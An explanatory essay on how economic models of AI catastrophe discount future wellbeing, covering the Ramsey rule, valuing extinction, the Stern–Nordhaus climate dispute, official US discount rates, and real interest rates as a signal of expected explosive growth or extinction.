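# Discounting the Future in Economic Models of AI Catastrophe

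## How economic models add up present and future wellbeing

Economic models of AI catastrophe weigh the gains from artificial intelligence, mainly faster growth in living standards, against the chance that it causes human extinction. They are part of growth economics and borrow many of their methods from older work on saving, the value of saving lives, and climate change. One of these methods, discounting, sets how much a future year or generation counts. It matters a great deal here because the gains from AI build up over decades and extinction would take away every year after it.

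*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) presents a typical version of the choice. AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1 percent. Society must decide how long to run the AI, if at all. In a second version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI, and with some probability everyone dies immediately.

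There are options between developing AI at full speed and not developing it at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how fast technology should advance when it raises consumption but may also end humanity. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out what share of GDP to spend on lowering the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. In Gan's main scenario, doing safety research first and catching up on development later can leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI), compared with 75 percent at full speed. Under the safety-first plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years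 of AI services. These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, without converting one into the other.

Most of the other models do make this kind of conversion. They use a social planner, a single decision-maker who picks the policy with the highest score on some measure of welfare. The usual measure is discounted utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with the weight on later wellbeing falling at a constant yearly rate.

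### Building the sum

Economists write a person's wellbeing, or utility, in a given year as u(c), where c is her consumption that year. Consumption is defined broadly. Greaves's draft survey *Discounting for climate change* (published in 2017 as *Discounting for Public Policy*) includes things without a market price, such as clean air and safety, as long as someone can estimate a reasonable price for them. Each extra unit of consumption raises utility by less than the one before. The curvature of utility, η, measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer. In the form that these AI papers use, an extra dollar is worth c^(-η), so someone twice as rich values it half as much if η = 1 and a quarter as much if η = 2.

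Economists then multiply one person's wellbeing by N(t), the number of people alive t years from today. This gives the wellbeing of the whole population in year t, provided that everyone consumes the same amount. That assumption removes all inequality among people living at the same time, and Greaves considers it the least innocuous of the standard simplifications. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)* (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), also include a version without N(t), in which the planner cares about average wellbeing regardless of how many people there are. If population grows at a steady yearly rate n, multiplying by N(t) has the same effect as lowering the discount rate by n.

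The discount factor is the weight that a unit of wellbeing in year t gets relative to a unit today. With a constant yearly rate ρ, called the pure rate of time preference, the factor is e^(-ρt). The rate is "pure" because it reduces the weight of wellbeing only for coming later, not for being uncertain or for going to somebody rich. A planner who doesn't care when wellbeing occurs can use the same formula with ρ set to zero, which makes the factor 1 in every year.

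The last component is the survival probability S(t), the chance that humanity still exists at time t. It depends on the hazard rate h, which is the chance per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard, S(t) is e^(-ht). If the hazard changes over time, the running total of the hazards up to t replaces ht. The chance of catastrophe over a period is less than the sum of the hazards, because each hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. In Gan's example, a monthly hazard of 0.01 sums to 0.12 over a year, but the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(-0.12), or about 11 percent. If the whole risk comes on the day of adoption, S(t) drops on that day and stays flat afterwards.

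Multiply these four things together and add them up over all future years:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(-ρt) · S(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

The integral is a sum over continuous time. The planner calculates W for each policy and chooses the one with the highest W.

If population and consumption are constant and the hazard is zero, W equals N·u(c)/ρ, so at ρ = 1 percent a year the entire future is worth 100 years of present wellbeing. Adding a hazard h of 1 percent a year changes W to N·u(c)/(ρ + h), which is 50 years' worth. Here h and ρ affect W in the same way, although h is a fact about danger and ρ is a judgment about value.

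*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) also accounts for births and ordinary deaths. In its model, the population grows through births at rate b and shrinks through deaths at rate m until extinction, after which it is zero. In the long run, each year's weight is (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) times the previous year's. When births equal deaths, the last two factors cancel, leaving 1 − h. Ordinary mortality then has no effect on the total because a newborn replaces each person who dies, whereas no one is born after extinction.

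The sum is usable only if it is finite. With no discounting and no hazard, a constant stream of wellbeing adds up to infinity, and so does a growing one if utility keeps rising fast enough. Growiec and Prettner therefore need ρ to be larger than (1 − η)g, where g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. If η is 0.7 and growth is 1.75 percent, ρ must be above about 0.5 percent. If η is above 1, any positive ρ is enough.

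### Discounting wellbeing and discounting goods

"The discount rate" can mean two different things. The rate ρ applies to wellbeing, while the consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a planner marks down an extra unit of consumption. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, separates two reasons people give for discounting. The ethical reason is that later wellbeing counts for less, and the economic reason is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra unit of goods will benefit them less.

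The Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, puts both grounds into one number. To derive it, ask how much consumption a planner would give up today in order to provide one extra unit in year t. (Leave extinction aside for the moment, so that S(t) = 1.)

An extra unit in year t raises wellbeing in that year by u'(c(t)), the slope of the utility function at that level of consumption. Population drops out, because if N people share the unit, each gets 1/N of it and there are N of them. From today's standpoint the gain counts for e^(-ρt) · u'(c(t)), while a unit given up today costs u'(c(0)). The most that the planner would give up is therefore the ratio

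R(t) = e^(-ρt) · u'(c(t)) / u'(c(0)).

The slope is c^(-η), as above. If consumption per person grows at rate g, it is e^(gt) times as high in year t as today, and the ratio of the two slopes is e^(-ηgt). So

R(t) = e^(-ρt) · e^(-ηgt) = e^(-(ρ + ηg)t),

which shrinks at the constant yearly rate

r = ρ + ηg.

If ρ = 1 percent, η = 2 and g = 2 percent, then r = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent. Over 50 years consumption grows 2.7-fold, and an extra unit of consumption then adds only about 14 percent as much wellbeing as it does now. Pure time preference cuts that by a further 39 percent, to 8 percent, so a project that costs $1 today has to yield more than about $12 in year 50 to be worthwhile. The planner still weights a unit of *wellbeing* in year 50 at 61 percent of a unit today, because only pure time preference, which accounts for one of the five percentage points, discounts wellbeing itself.

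This difference is crucial for extinction, because a future year of life is not a good, and it would be a mistake to discount it at 5 percent as if it were. The calculation can be done in goods, but it takes an extra step. The value of a year of life, measured in consumption, is u(c)/u'(c), which rises as people get richer in the AI models with η of 1 or more. If we convert a year of life in year 50 into goods at the value people will put on it then, and discount those goods at r, the growth terms cancel and the result is the same as discounting the wellbeing at ρ.

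The Ramsey rule also holds only for small changes along an otherwise fixed path. Greaves still defends its use in climate policy because it can at least show whether a plan contains too much or too little mitigation. That defence works less well for a yes-or-no decision to adopt a technology that may kill everyone, because there are no small steps to test. Models of such decisions compare W with and without the technology. The planner's impatience enters through ρ, and consumption growth and the curvature of u enter through u(c(t)).

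### What a rate does over time

A constant discount rate compounds, so a small difference between rates becomes a large difference in weight over time. The table shows the weight left on one unit after a given number of years, e^(-rate × years). The formula is the same for wellbeing discounted at ρ and goods discounted at r.

| Yearly rate | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
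| 0.1 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 1 percent | 61 percent | 37 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 3 percent | 22 percent | 5 percent | 0.00003 percent |

At 3 percent, one unit today outweighs three million units in 500 years.

If yearly wellbeing stays constant, the weight at year 100 is also the share of the future's total value that lies beyond year 100. For extinction, this is the more useful reading, since it gives the share of the loss that lies more than a century away. That share is 90 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent and 5 percent when ρ is 3 percent. Growiec and Prettner use values of ρ from 0.2 to 5 percent, so the share in their calculations ranges from 82 percent to less than 1 percent. Economists and philosophers have argued about the right value of ρ for about a century, most heatedly over climate change.

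### Why extinction counts as zero

Years after extinction add nothing to W. Expected wellbeing in year t is S(t) times the wellbeing of a living population, plus 1 − S(t) times the value of a year with no people, which economists set to zero. Jones points out in the 2023 paper that the choice of zero is arbitrary. But with extinction set at zero, the wellbeing of a living population has to be positive, or the planner will prefer extinction.

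Without a correction, the usual utility formula can rank an empty world above a populated one. For η = 2, the formula is −1/c, where c is consumption. If consumption today is set to 1, a year at today's standard of living scores −1, and a year at double that standard scores −0.5. The richer year correctly scores higher, but every score is negative, so an empty world, which scores 0, ranks above them all. Jones fixes this by adding a constant, ū, to the formula.

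In much of economics, the constant ū makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to any two policies with the same population and the same chance of survival. When the policies differ in S(t), it adds more to the one with more expected years of life, so the size of ū largely determines how bad extinction is. Jones sets ū from the value that people place on small reductions in their own risk of dying. American figures of around $10 million per life, for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, imply about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. With η = 2, matching that ratio requires a ū of 7. A year at today's consumption then has a utility of 6, a year at double that consumption has a utility of 6.5, and utility cannot exceed 7 however much a person consumes.

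Growiec and Prettner instead give a score of zero to a life at the minimum consumption that keeps people alive, the same score as no life. They measure consumption in multiples of that minimum and assume that it never falls lower. No year of human life can therefore count as worse than extinction, and a future in which people survive in misery cannot have a negative total.

Valuing extinction at zero also limits the loss to the wellbeing that people would otherwise have had. The sum leaves out other animals, nature for its own sake, and any loss from the end of humanity beyond the missing lives. Jones notes that his planner therefore treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. He grants that many people feel the two are different, and that respecting this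 feeling could mean accepting less risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people feel this way because they can hedge against their own deaths by having children, and extinction removes that hedge.

The reason for the zero also differs between the two versions of the sum. If the planner cares about average wellbeing, zero after extinction is a convention, because average wellbeing is undefined when nobody exists. If the planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, zero follows from N = 0. But that planner is comparing futures with different numbers of people, and so has to accept total utilitarianism, on which an extra person with a good life makes the world better. The standard discounting framework, as Greaves observes, avoids this commitment by taking population as given, but a model of extinction cannot do so.

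## The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, and what carries over to AI

The best-known argument about discount rates started with the *Stern Review* (2006), a report on the economics of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions, starting at once. William Nordhaus, who had built DICE, one of the first and most widely used models of the economy and the climate together, preferred to start with small cuts and deepen them over the century. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he replied that Stern's conclusion depends decisively on a near-zero ρ together with a particular utility function.

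### The two sets of numbers

Stern used ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 1, and expected consumption per person to grow by about 1.3 percent a year, so r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent. He set ρ above zero only to allow for the chance of extinction, not because he thought welfare matters less when it comes later. On these numbers, unchecked climate change does as much harm as losing at least 5 percent of world GDP every year forever, and perhaps 20 percent. Stabilising greenhouse gases would cost about 1 percent of GDP a year, far less than the harm from leaving climate change unchecked.

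Nordhaus used ρ = 1.5 percent and η = 2 in the 2007 version of DICE. With growth of about 2 percent a year, r comes to 5.5 percent. His best policy had a carbon price of about $35 per ton of carbon in 2015, rising over the century. When he ran the same model with Stern's ρ and η, the 2015 price was about $360.

The last three rows of this table follow from the first four by the formulas of the previous section.

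| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 0.1 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Curvature of utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth rate (g) | 1.3 percent | 2 percent |
| Consumption discount rate (r) | 1.4 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Weight on goods in 100 years | 25 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Weight on wellbeing in 100 years | 90 percent | 22 percent |
| Value of the whole future, if yearly wellbeing stays constant | 1,000 years' worth | 67 years' worth |

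Stern gives goods 100 years from now about sixty times the weight that Nordhaus does, but gives wellbeing at that distance only about four times the weight. Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their values of r come from ρ. The other 2.7 come from ηg, because Nordhaus expects faster growth and also thinks an extra dollar loses value faster as people get richer.

Nordhaus ran DICE a third time to show how much this matters. He kept ρ at Stern's 0.1 percent but raised η to about 3, which brought r back to roughly the return on capital. The carbon price for 2015 fell back almost to its level under his own parameters. So a planner can value future wellbeing almost as much as present wellbeing and still favor slow action on climate change, as long as she thinks her descendants will be rich and gain little from an extra dollar.

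Nordhaus also used an example to show how much people today would have to give up under Stern's parameters. In it, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1 percent every year from 2200, forever. The world should pay up to 56 percent of one year's consumption now to remove the wrinkle under Stern's parameters, but only about 0.003 percent under Nordhaus's. When η = 1, as in Stern's parameters, losing 0.1 percent of consumption lowers utility by about 0.001 units however rich people are, so growth does nothing to shrink the loss. Adding up 0.001 × e^(-0.001t) over all the years from about t = 195 gives 0.82, which is also the utility lost by giving up 56 percent of a single year's consumption.

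Nordhaus meant this as a reductio, and it does show that Stern's total depends on centuries nobody can forecast. Half of the 0.82 comes from after about 2890. But a small loss that goes on forever is a big loss in total, and someone who thinks later people matter as much as we do could accept the result.

### The moral case for a rate near zero

Economists call Stern's approach prescriptive because he chose ρ and η by asking how a society ought to treat later generations. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach and chose values that make the model match the returns and saving observed in real economies.

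The prescriptive case goes back at least to the 1920s. Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that people see their own future pleasures as smaller than they will be, because of a defect in our "telescopic faculty", and so save too little even for themselves. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments against earlier ones, and blamed the habit on weak imagination. On this view, impatience is a mistake that governments have no reason to copy.

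Derek Parfit and Tyler Cowen gave a more careful argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They asked whether each reason people give for discounting was really about time. If the reason is uncertainty, they argued, we should discount uncertain benefits whether they are near or far. If it is that later people may be richer, we should give less weight to benefits for rich people, without penalising later people who turn out to be poor. Factors like these correlate only roughly with time, so a rate that depends on time alone gets the exceptions wrong. In W, S(t) and u(c) already cover survival and wealth, so ρ stands only for lateness, which Parfit and Cowen thought doesn't matter.

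John Broome, who has worked as both an economist and a philosopher, also defends impartiality between generations. He objects to inferring the discount rate from markets because only people alive today can trade in them, even though someone born in 2200 has a large stake in today's carbon emissions.

A simple calculation supports the prescriptive view. With ρ at 1.5 percent, saving one life today outweighs saving 1,800 lives in 500 years, even if those people were certain to exist and to live just as well. The prescriptive view is hard to fault as a judgment about which outcomes are better. The more promising replies are about what a government should do, since its decision may depend on more than an impartial ranking of outcomes.

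### Replies from markets, saving and special duties

Nordhaus replied that a generation that cares about its descendants should put its money in ordinary investments rather than in climate projects that return less, and leave them the proceeds to cope with a warmer world. If ordinary investments earn 5.5 percent a year, a dollar invested today becomes about $245 in a century, while a climate project that returns 1.4 percent turns it into about $4.

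This is right as advice about which project to pick, provided that someone actually invests the dollar and leaves it alone for a century. But the market return alone doesn't determine ρ, because the Ramsey rule still has two unknowns, ρ and η, after we settle on a growth rate. Nordhaus's pair fits a return of 5.5 percent with growth of 2 percent, but so do ρ = 0.1 percent with η = 2.7 and ρ = 3.5 percent with η = 1. Economists need other evidence to choose among these pairs, such as how people behave when they face risk.

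Stern was still arguing his side in 2014, when he wrote in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* that many discussions of discounting had gone wrong by overlooking problems with market information and paying too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage matters because the Ramsey rule holds only for small changes, and large enough damage would leave people poorer than the planner assumed when calculating the discount rate.

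Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta had a different worry, about how much a patient planner would have to save. Take a simple economy in which capital earns a fixed return r and nothing else produces anything. By the Ramsey rule, the planner wants consumption to grow at g = (r − ρ)/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate, which means saving a share g/r of income, or

(r − ρ) / (ηr).

With a return of 4 percent and Stern's ρ and η, the share of income saved is 3.9/4, or 97.5 percent. People would have to live on a fortieth of what they earn so that their descendants could be enormously rich. Dasgupta made this calculation in a 2007 commentary on the *Stern Review* and found the result absurd. He thought η was too low and left ρ near zero. Raising η to 2 reduces the share saved to 49 percent, and raising it to 3 reduces it to 33 percent. Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), concluded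 instead that morality doesn't require any generation to be fully impartial between itself and all the others.

I think the economy in this example is doing a lot of the work.

Dasgupta's model leaves out labour and new technology, which also produce output. If capital earns 30 percent of income and 5 percent of it wears out each year, the planner wants to invest a share of income equal to 0.3 × (g + 5)/(r + 5), where g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate, both in percent. That share is 30 percent with Stern's numbers and 20 percent with Nordhaus's, and neither is far from what the world invests now. Automation could make the planner's share implausibly high again, since an economy in which machines do nearly all the work is much more like the one in Dasgupta's model.

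A last group of critics thinks that people are morally allowed to favour those close to them. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complained that Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, on which a person's duties to others depend partly on their relationship to her. They traced this view back to David Hume and thought it likely that most people around the world feel this way about later generations. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (δ is his symbol for ρ), Andreas Mogensen develops the view into what he calls discounting for kinship. He thinks it works best for decisions that concern the global community as a whole.

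If kinship made our concern halve with every 30-year generation, ρ would be 2.3 percent, which is higher than Nordhaus's. But it's not clear why concern should keep halving. A woman may care more about her grandchildren than about strangers in 2300, but she has no obvious reason to care less about strangers in 2400 than about strangers in 2300. The weight she gives to future people would then fall for a few generations and level off, which no constant ρ can represent. Parfit also objected that special ties allow us to give our children more help than we give strangers, but don't allow us to do strangers serious harm. We can't tell from the kinship argument whether gambling with extinction is more like withholding help or more like doing harm.

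### What experts recommend and what the US government uses

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts about the right risk-free discount rate, r, for long-term public projects. They asked for r and, separately, for its components, such as pure time preference and the effect of growing wealth. The median r was 2 percent, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. In the working-paper version, the mean is 2.27 percent and the answers range from 0 to 10 percent, but over 90 percent of the experts could accept a rate somewhere between 1 and 3 percent. The 2 percent median is much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's, although the comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus because his 5.5 percent is a return on capital and includes some reward for risk.

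The experts agreed much less about ρ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent, according to the article as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). The experts also recommended giving normative questions more weight than observed behaviour, though most wanted to use both. Most didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule in choosing r, so their answers shouldn't be treated as Ramsey calculations.

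For extinction, the consensus on 2 percent is of limited use, because experts can agree on r while disagreeing on ρ. Suppose two experts both expect growth of 2 percent, and one reaches r = 2 percent with ρ = 0 and η = 1, the other with ρ = 1.5 percent and η = 0.25. They will approve the same small public projects. But with constant yearly wellbeing and no hazard, the first expert assigns the whole future infinite value, while the second values it at 67 years' worth of present wellbeing. A later survey by Frikk Nesje and colleagues, *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023), found a similar kind of agreement between the two professions.

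Official American discount rates are also values of r. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets them in circulars to federal agencies. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which covers regulations, OMB told agencies to use 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced these with a uniform 2 percent in November 2023, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, published by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research network. National Law Review reports that the default rate for long-term effects fell gradually from 2.0 percent for the years up to 2079 to 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. Agencies were to account for lost private investment separately, using the shadow price of capital, as described in an overview titled *Circular A-4* (2025).

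President Trump ordered the revision's withdrawal in Executive Order 14192, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. This restored the 2003 circular and its rates of 3 and 7 percent, which EDGI reports that the Environmental Protection Agency is telling its staff to follow. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the circular on federal programs, which has a standard rate of 7 percent. A benefit 100 years away keeps 14 percent of its value at a discount rate of 2 percent, but less than 0.1 percent at 7 percent.

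### From climate damage to extinction

In the models that Stern and Nordhaus used, climate change mostly makes future people somewhat poorer than they would otherwise have been. The losses are spread over centuries and fall on people who are, on average, better off than we are. That is why so much of the dispute was about r, and why Nordhaus could adopt Stern's ρ and still arrive at his own climate policy by raising η.

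A planner with ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 3 would act slowly on climate change, but she would still count extinction as a loss of 1,000 years of present wellbeing if yearly wellbeing stayed constant, because η doesn't affect the weight of a future year of life. It does affect how much she wants the growth that AI might bring, and a high η makes her more cautious. In Jones's calibration, a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption. With η = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 to 6.9. With η = 1, and the constant in the utility function set to give the same starting point, the same rise takes it from 6 to 8.3. So Nordhaus's value of η, which helped to justify a slow start on climate policy, is a reason to be more careful with AI than Stern's value would suggest.

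His ρ has the opposite effect, though a smaller one than one might expect. Suppose that yearly wellbeing and population stay constant, and that a policy lowers a one-time risk of extinction by one in ten thousand. At ρ = 1.5 percent the planner gains 67 × 6 / 10,000, or about 4 percent of a year's world consumption. At ρ = 0.1 percent she gains 60 percent. This fifteenfold difference matters a lot for budgets, but even the smaller gain is worth several trillion dollars, so adopting Nordhaus's ρ doesn't justify treating extinction as a minor problem. Nor does some delay before the catastrophe change this much, since an extinction ten years from now keeps 86 percent of its weight at ρ = 1.5 percent.

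The descriptive approach is harder to apply to extinction than to climate change. In his argument about returns, Nordhaus assumed that people today can compensate future people by leaving them more capital. After extinction there is no one to compensate, and the capital is worthless. His argument still applies to choosing among safety measures, because a government could invest money now and spend the larger sum on safety later if the danger is far enough away.

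Market rates also mostly reflect trade-offs within a single life. Someone who saves for retirement shows how she weighs her consumption at 70 against her consumption at 40. Part of her impatience is a reasonable response to the chance that she won't live to 70. About 1 percent of people die in a typical year in a rich country, so ordinary mortality could account for much of a ρ of 1.5 percent. A planner who copied that rate would be discounting humanity's future because individuals die, even though, as *The Paradox of Doom* showed, deaths drop out of the total when births replace them. Bequests tell us a bit more, since parents give up consumption for children who will outlive them. But bequests only show how much parents want to give to heirs who will exist, not how much they would give up to have heirs at all, let alone a tenth generation of them.

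The moral replies to Stern also need some adjusting for AI. Arrow and Dasgupta worried about poor people making sacrifices for rich ones. That unfairness is less obvious when a generation pays for safety, because it gives its descendants the chance to exist rather than adding to the wealth of people who already have plenty. The sacrifice could still be too much to ask if ρ is near zero and safety spending keeps working at very large scales. An AI catastrophe within the next decade or two would also kill the people to whom we have special duties. A planner who cared only about people alive today would still want to prevent it, and kinship discounting would affect only how much later generations add to the case.

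Economists who write about AI have not split into two camps as clearly as climate economists did. Growiec and Prettner try values of ρ from 0.2 to 5 percent, a range that runs from close to Stern's value to far above Nordhaus's. With constant wellbeing and no hazard, the future is worth 500 years of the present at 0.2 percent and 20 years at 5 percent. Jones takes a descriptive approach to a different parameter, the value of life. His evidence is relevant because it is about death, but it concerns one person's death at a time.

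Cowen is firmly on the prescriptive side, with a ρ of zero. His Marginal Revolution post about the expert survey refers readers to his book *Stubborn Attachments* for his views on discounting. He still argued in 2023 for going ahead with AI. He thinks that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a technology this large, and that steady growth over centuries is the best thing we can leave to later generations. A planner with ρ = 0 counts extinction as a greater loss than Nordhaus's planner does, but she also gives full weight to centuries of faster growth, so she can't decide whether to go ahead from ρ alone.

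## What very fast growth does to the discount rate

With ρ = 1 percent, η = 2 and growth of 2 percent a year, the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg, gives a consumption discount rate of 5 percent. If AI raises growth to the 10 percent that Jones assumes, r becomes 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 percent. Goods that arrive in 20 years are then worth about 1.5 percent as much as the same goods today (e^(-0.21 × 20) ≈ 0.015). A project that costs $1 million now and produces only goods would have to return about $67 million in year 20 to break even.

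Nearly all of the discounting comes from the ηg term. After 20 years of 10 percent growth, people consume 7.4 times as much as they do now, so with η = 2 an extra dollar adds about 1/55 as much wellbeing as it does today. Pure time preference reduces the value of that dollar by a further 18 percent.

Growiec and Prettner consider even faster growth. They think that once machines can do every essential task, output could grow almost as fast as the stock of computing hardware, which they estimate has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. The number of human brains limits growth today, but people can keep adding hardware. At 30 percent growth, r is 61 percent, and goods 20 years away are worth practically nothing now.

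### Why lives keep their weight

Extinction in 20 years still matters despite very fast growth, because the value of a year of life measured in goods, u(c)/u'(c), rises about as fast as the ηg term shrinks the value of those goods.

Under Jones's utility function for η = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, a year of life today is worth six years' consumption, or $240,000 for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. After 20 years at 10 percent growth, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/7.4 = 6.86, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/54.6 of what it is worth today. A year of life is then worth 6.86 × 54.6 = 375 times today's yearly consumption, or $15 million. Discounting the $15 million at 21 percent for 20 years gives about $225,000, or 94 percent of the value of a year of life today. Discounting $240,000 in the same way, without accounting for the rise in the value of a year of life, would give $3,600.

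Working directly in wellbeing gives the same answer more simply. After 20 years, pure time preference reduces the weight on wellbeing to 82 percent. A year of life in the richer world is 14 percent better than one today, so a life-year then counts for about 94 percent as much as one now (0.82 × 1.14). If the quality of life stayed the same, the planner would discount a life-year at the rate of pure time preference, ρ.

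The figure of $15 million for a year of life is a price for small risks. A person who consumes about $300,000 a year could not pay that sum outright, but would give up about 5 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing that year, compared with 0.6 percent today.

The same calculation for three growth rates, with ρ = 1 percent and η = 2, looks like this:

| Growth rate (g) | Consumption discount rate (r) | Weight on goods in 20 years | Value of a life-year in 20 years, in years of today's consumption | Weight on a life-year in 20 years |
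|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 5 percent | 37 percent | 14 | 86 percent |
| 10 percent | 21 percent | 1.5 percent | 375 | 94 percent |
| 30 percent | 61 percent | 0.0005 percent | 1.1 million | 95 percent |

These numbers are only illustrative, because Jones fits the utility function to how people trade money against small risks at today's incomes, and nobody has seen a whole population consume $300,000 a head, let alone 400 times what it consumes now. But the cancellation doesn't depend on η. With η = 1 and 10 percent growth, r is 11 percent and goods in 20 years keep 11 percent of their weight, while a life-year then counts for 109 percent of one today, because its utility rises from 6 to 8.

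So high growth reduces the weight of AI's later consumption gains but not of the later lives that would be lost to extinction. With η = 2, a year of life in year 20 has a utility of 6.33 if growth stays at 2 percent and 6.86 if AI raises it to 10 percent. AI adds 0.53 to that year, and extinction would remove twelve times as much. By year 100, ordinary growth alone has raised utility to 6.86, and AI adds only 0.14. Most of AI's benefit to this planner comes from reaching that standard of living 80 years sooner. With η = 1, AI's contribution keeps growing, and by year 100 it equals all the utility that extinction would remove from a world without AI. The risk a planner should accept therefore depends heavily on η.

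### Real interest rates as a forecast

The ηg term should also show up in financial markets. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to ask whether investors expect AI either to push world economic growth above 30 percent a year or to cause human extinction.

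Adding the extinction hazard to the Ramsey rule gives a market rate of

r = ρ + h + ηg.

The hazard raises the rate because a bond is worthless to its owner if she isn't alive to collect. Ordinary death has a weaker effect, since she may be saving for her children, but extinction leaves no heirs. With the values used above, 30 percent growth would raise the rate from 5 percent to 61 percent. An extinction hazard of 10 percent a year would raise it to 15 percent, as would 7 percent growth with no hazard. A high rate could therefore reflect either fast growth or a high risk of extinction, but a low rate should be evidence against both. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise or lower their prices by increasing both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

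Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and real rates move together using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They treat this pattern as only suggestive because the longest series starts in 1985 and so contains very few separate 20-year periods. They also compared changes in real rates with changes in long-term growth forecasts and with the arrival of valuable patents, and used inflation forecasts from 89 countries to calculate real rates on ordinary bonds. These tests also supported a positive relationship, although several earlier studies, many using short-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative one. None of the data come from an economy growing at close to 30 percent a year, so the extrapolation to AI rests on theory.

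Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post in January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of imminent explosive growth or extinction, but investors could easily still see a 10 percent chance of one. A bond's price is an average of its value across possible futures, and futures in which the payment is worthless count as zero. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that within 30 years everyone is dead, or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. That lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10 percent, which raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 25 percent chance raises the yield by about 1 point, and a 50 percent chance by 2.3 points.

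### Who sets the rate, and what else moves it

Someone who expects to be rich in 2035 can't usually borrow against that expectation. Chow and colleagues reasonably answer that people can still save less, and they argue that the result holds in models where people can't fully insure themselves. It's less clear that a convinced minority could move the market, because their own savings are small next to the stock of government debt. To have a bigger effect, they would need to bet against bonds with other people's money, and a bet on extinction pays only if other investors become frightened before it happens. Central banks and pension funds also hold many bonds for policy or regulatory reasons that have little to do with their forecasts of AI.

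Fear of a lesser disaster also works against this test, which looks for a rise in the real rate. If people think AI might leave them alive but poor, they save more by buying safe bonds, and that lowers the rate.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, which matters for the planner as well as for bond investors. If AI mainly produced more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would quickly lose value. But if it produced treatments and products that no amount of money can buy today, people might save their dollars until those things exist, and the ηg term would overstate how fast an extra dollar loses value.

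Real rates have risen since 2023, but there are several possible reasons. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic, and borrowing by AI companies to build data centres was probably adding to it. In his view, market rates rule out confident expectations of 30 percent growth any time soon, but expectations of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect. The rise extends beyond the United States. Haver Analytics, a data company, reports that the average estimated neutral real rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy) in eleven advanced economies has recovered to about 1.2 percent, the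 highest since before the financial crisis.

### Bond yields when new models come out

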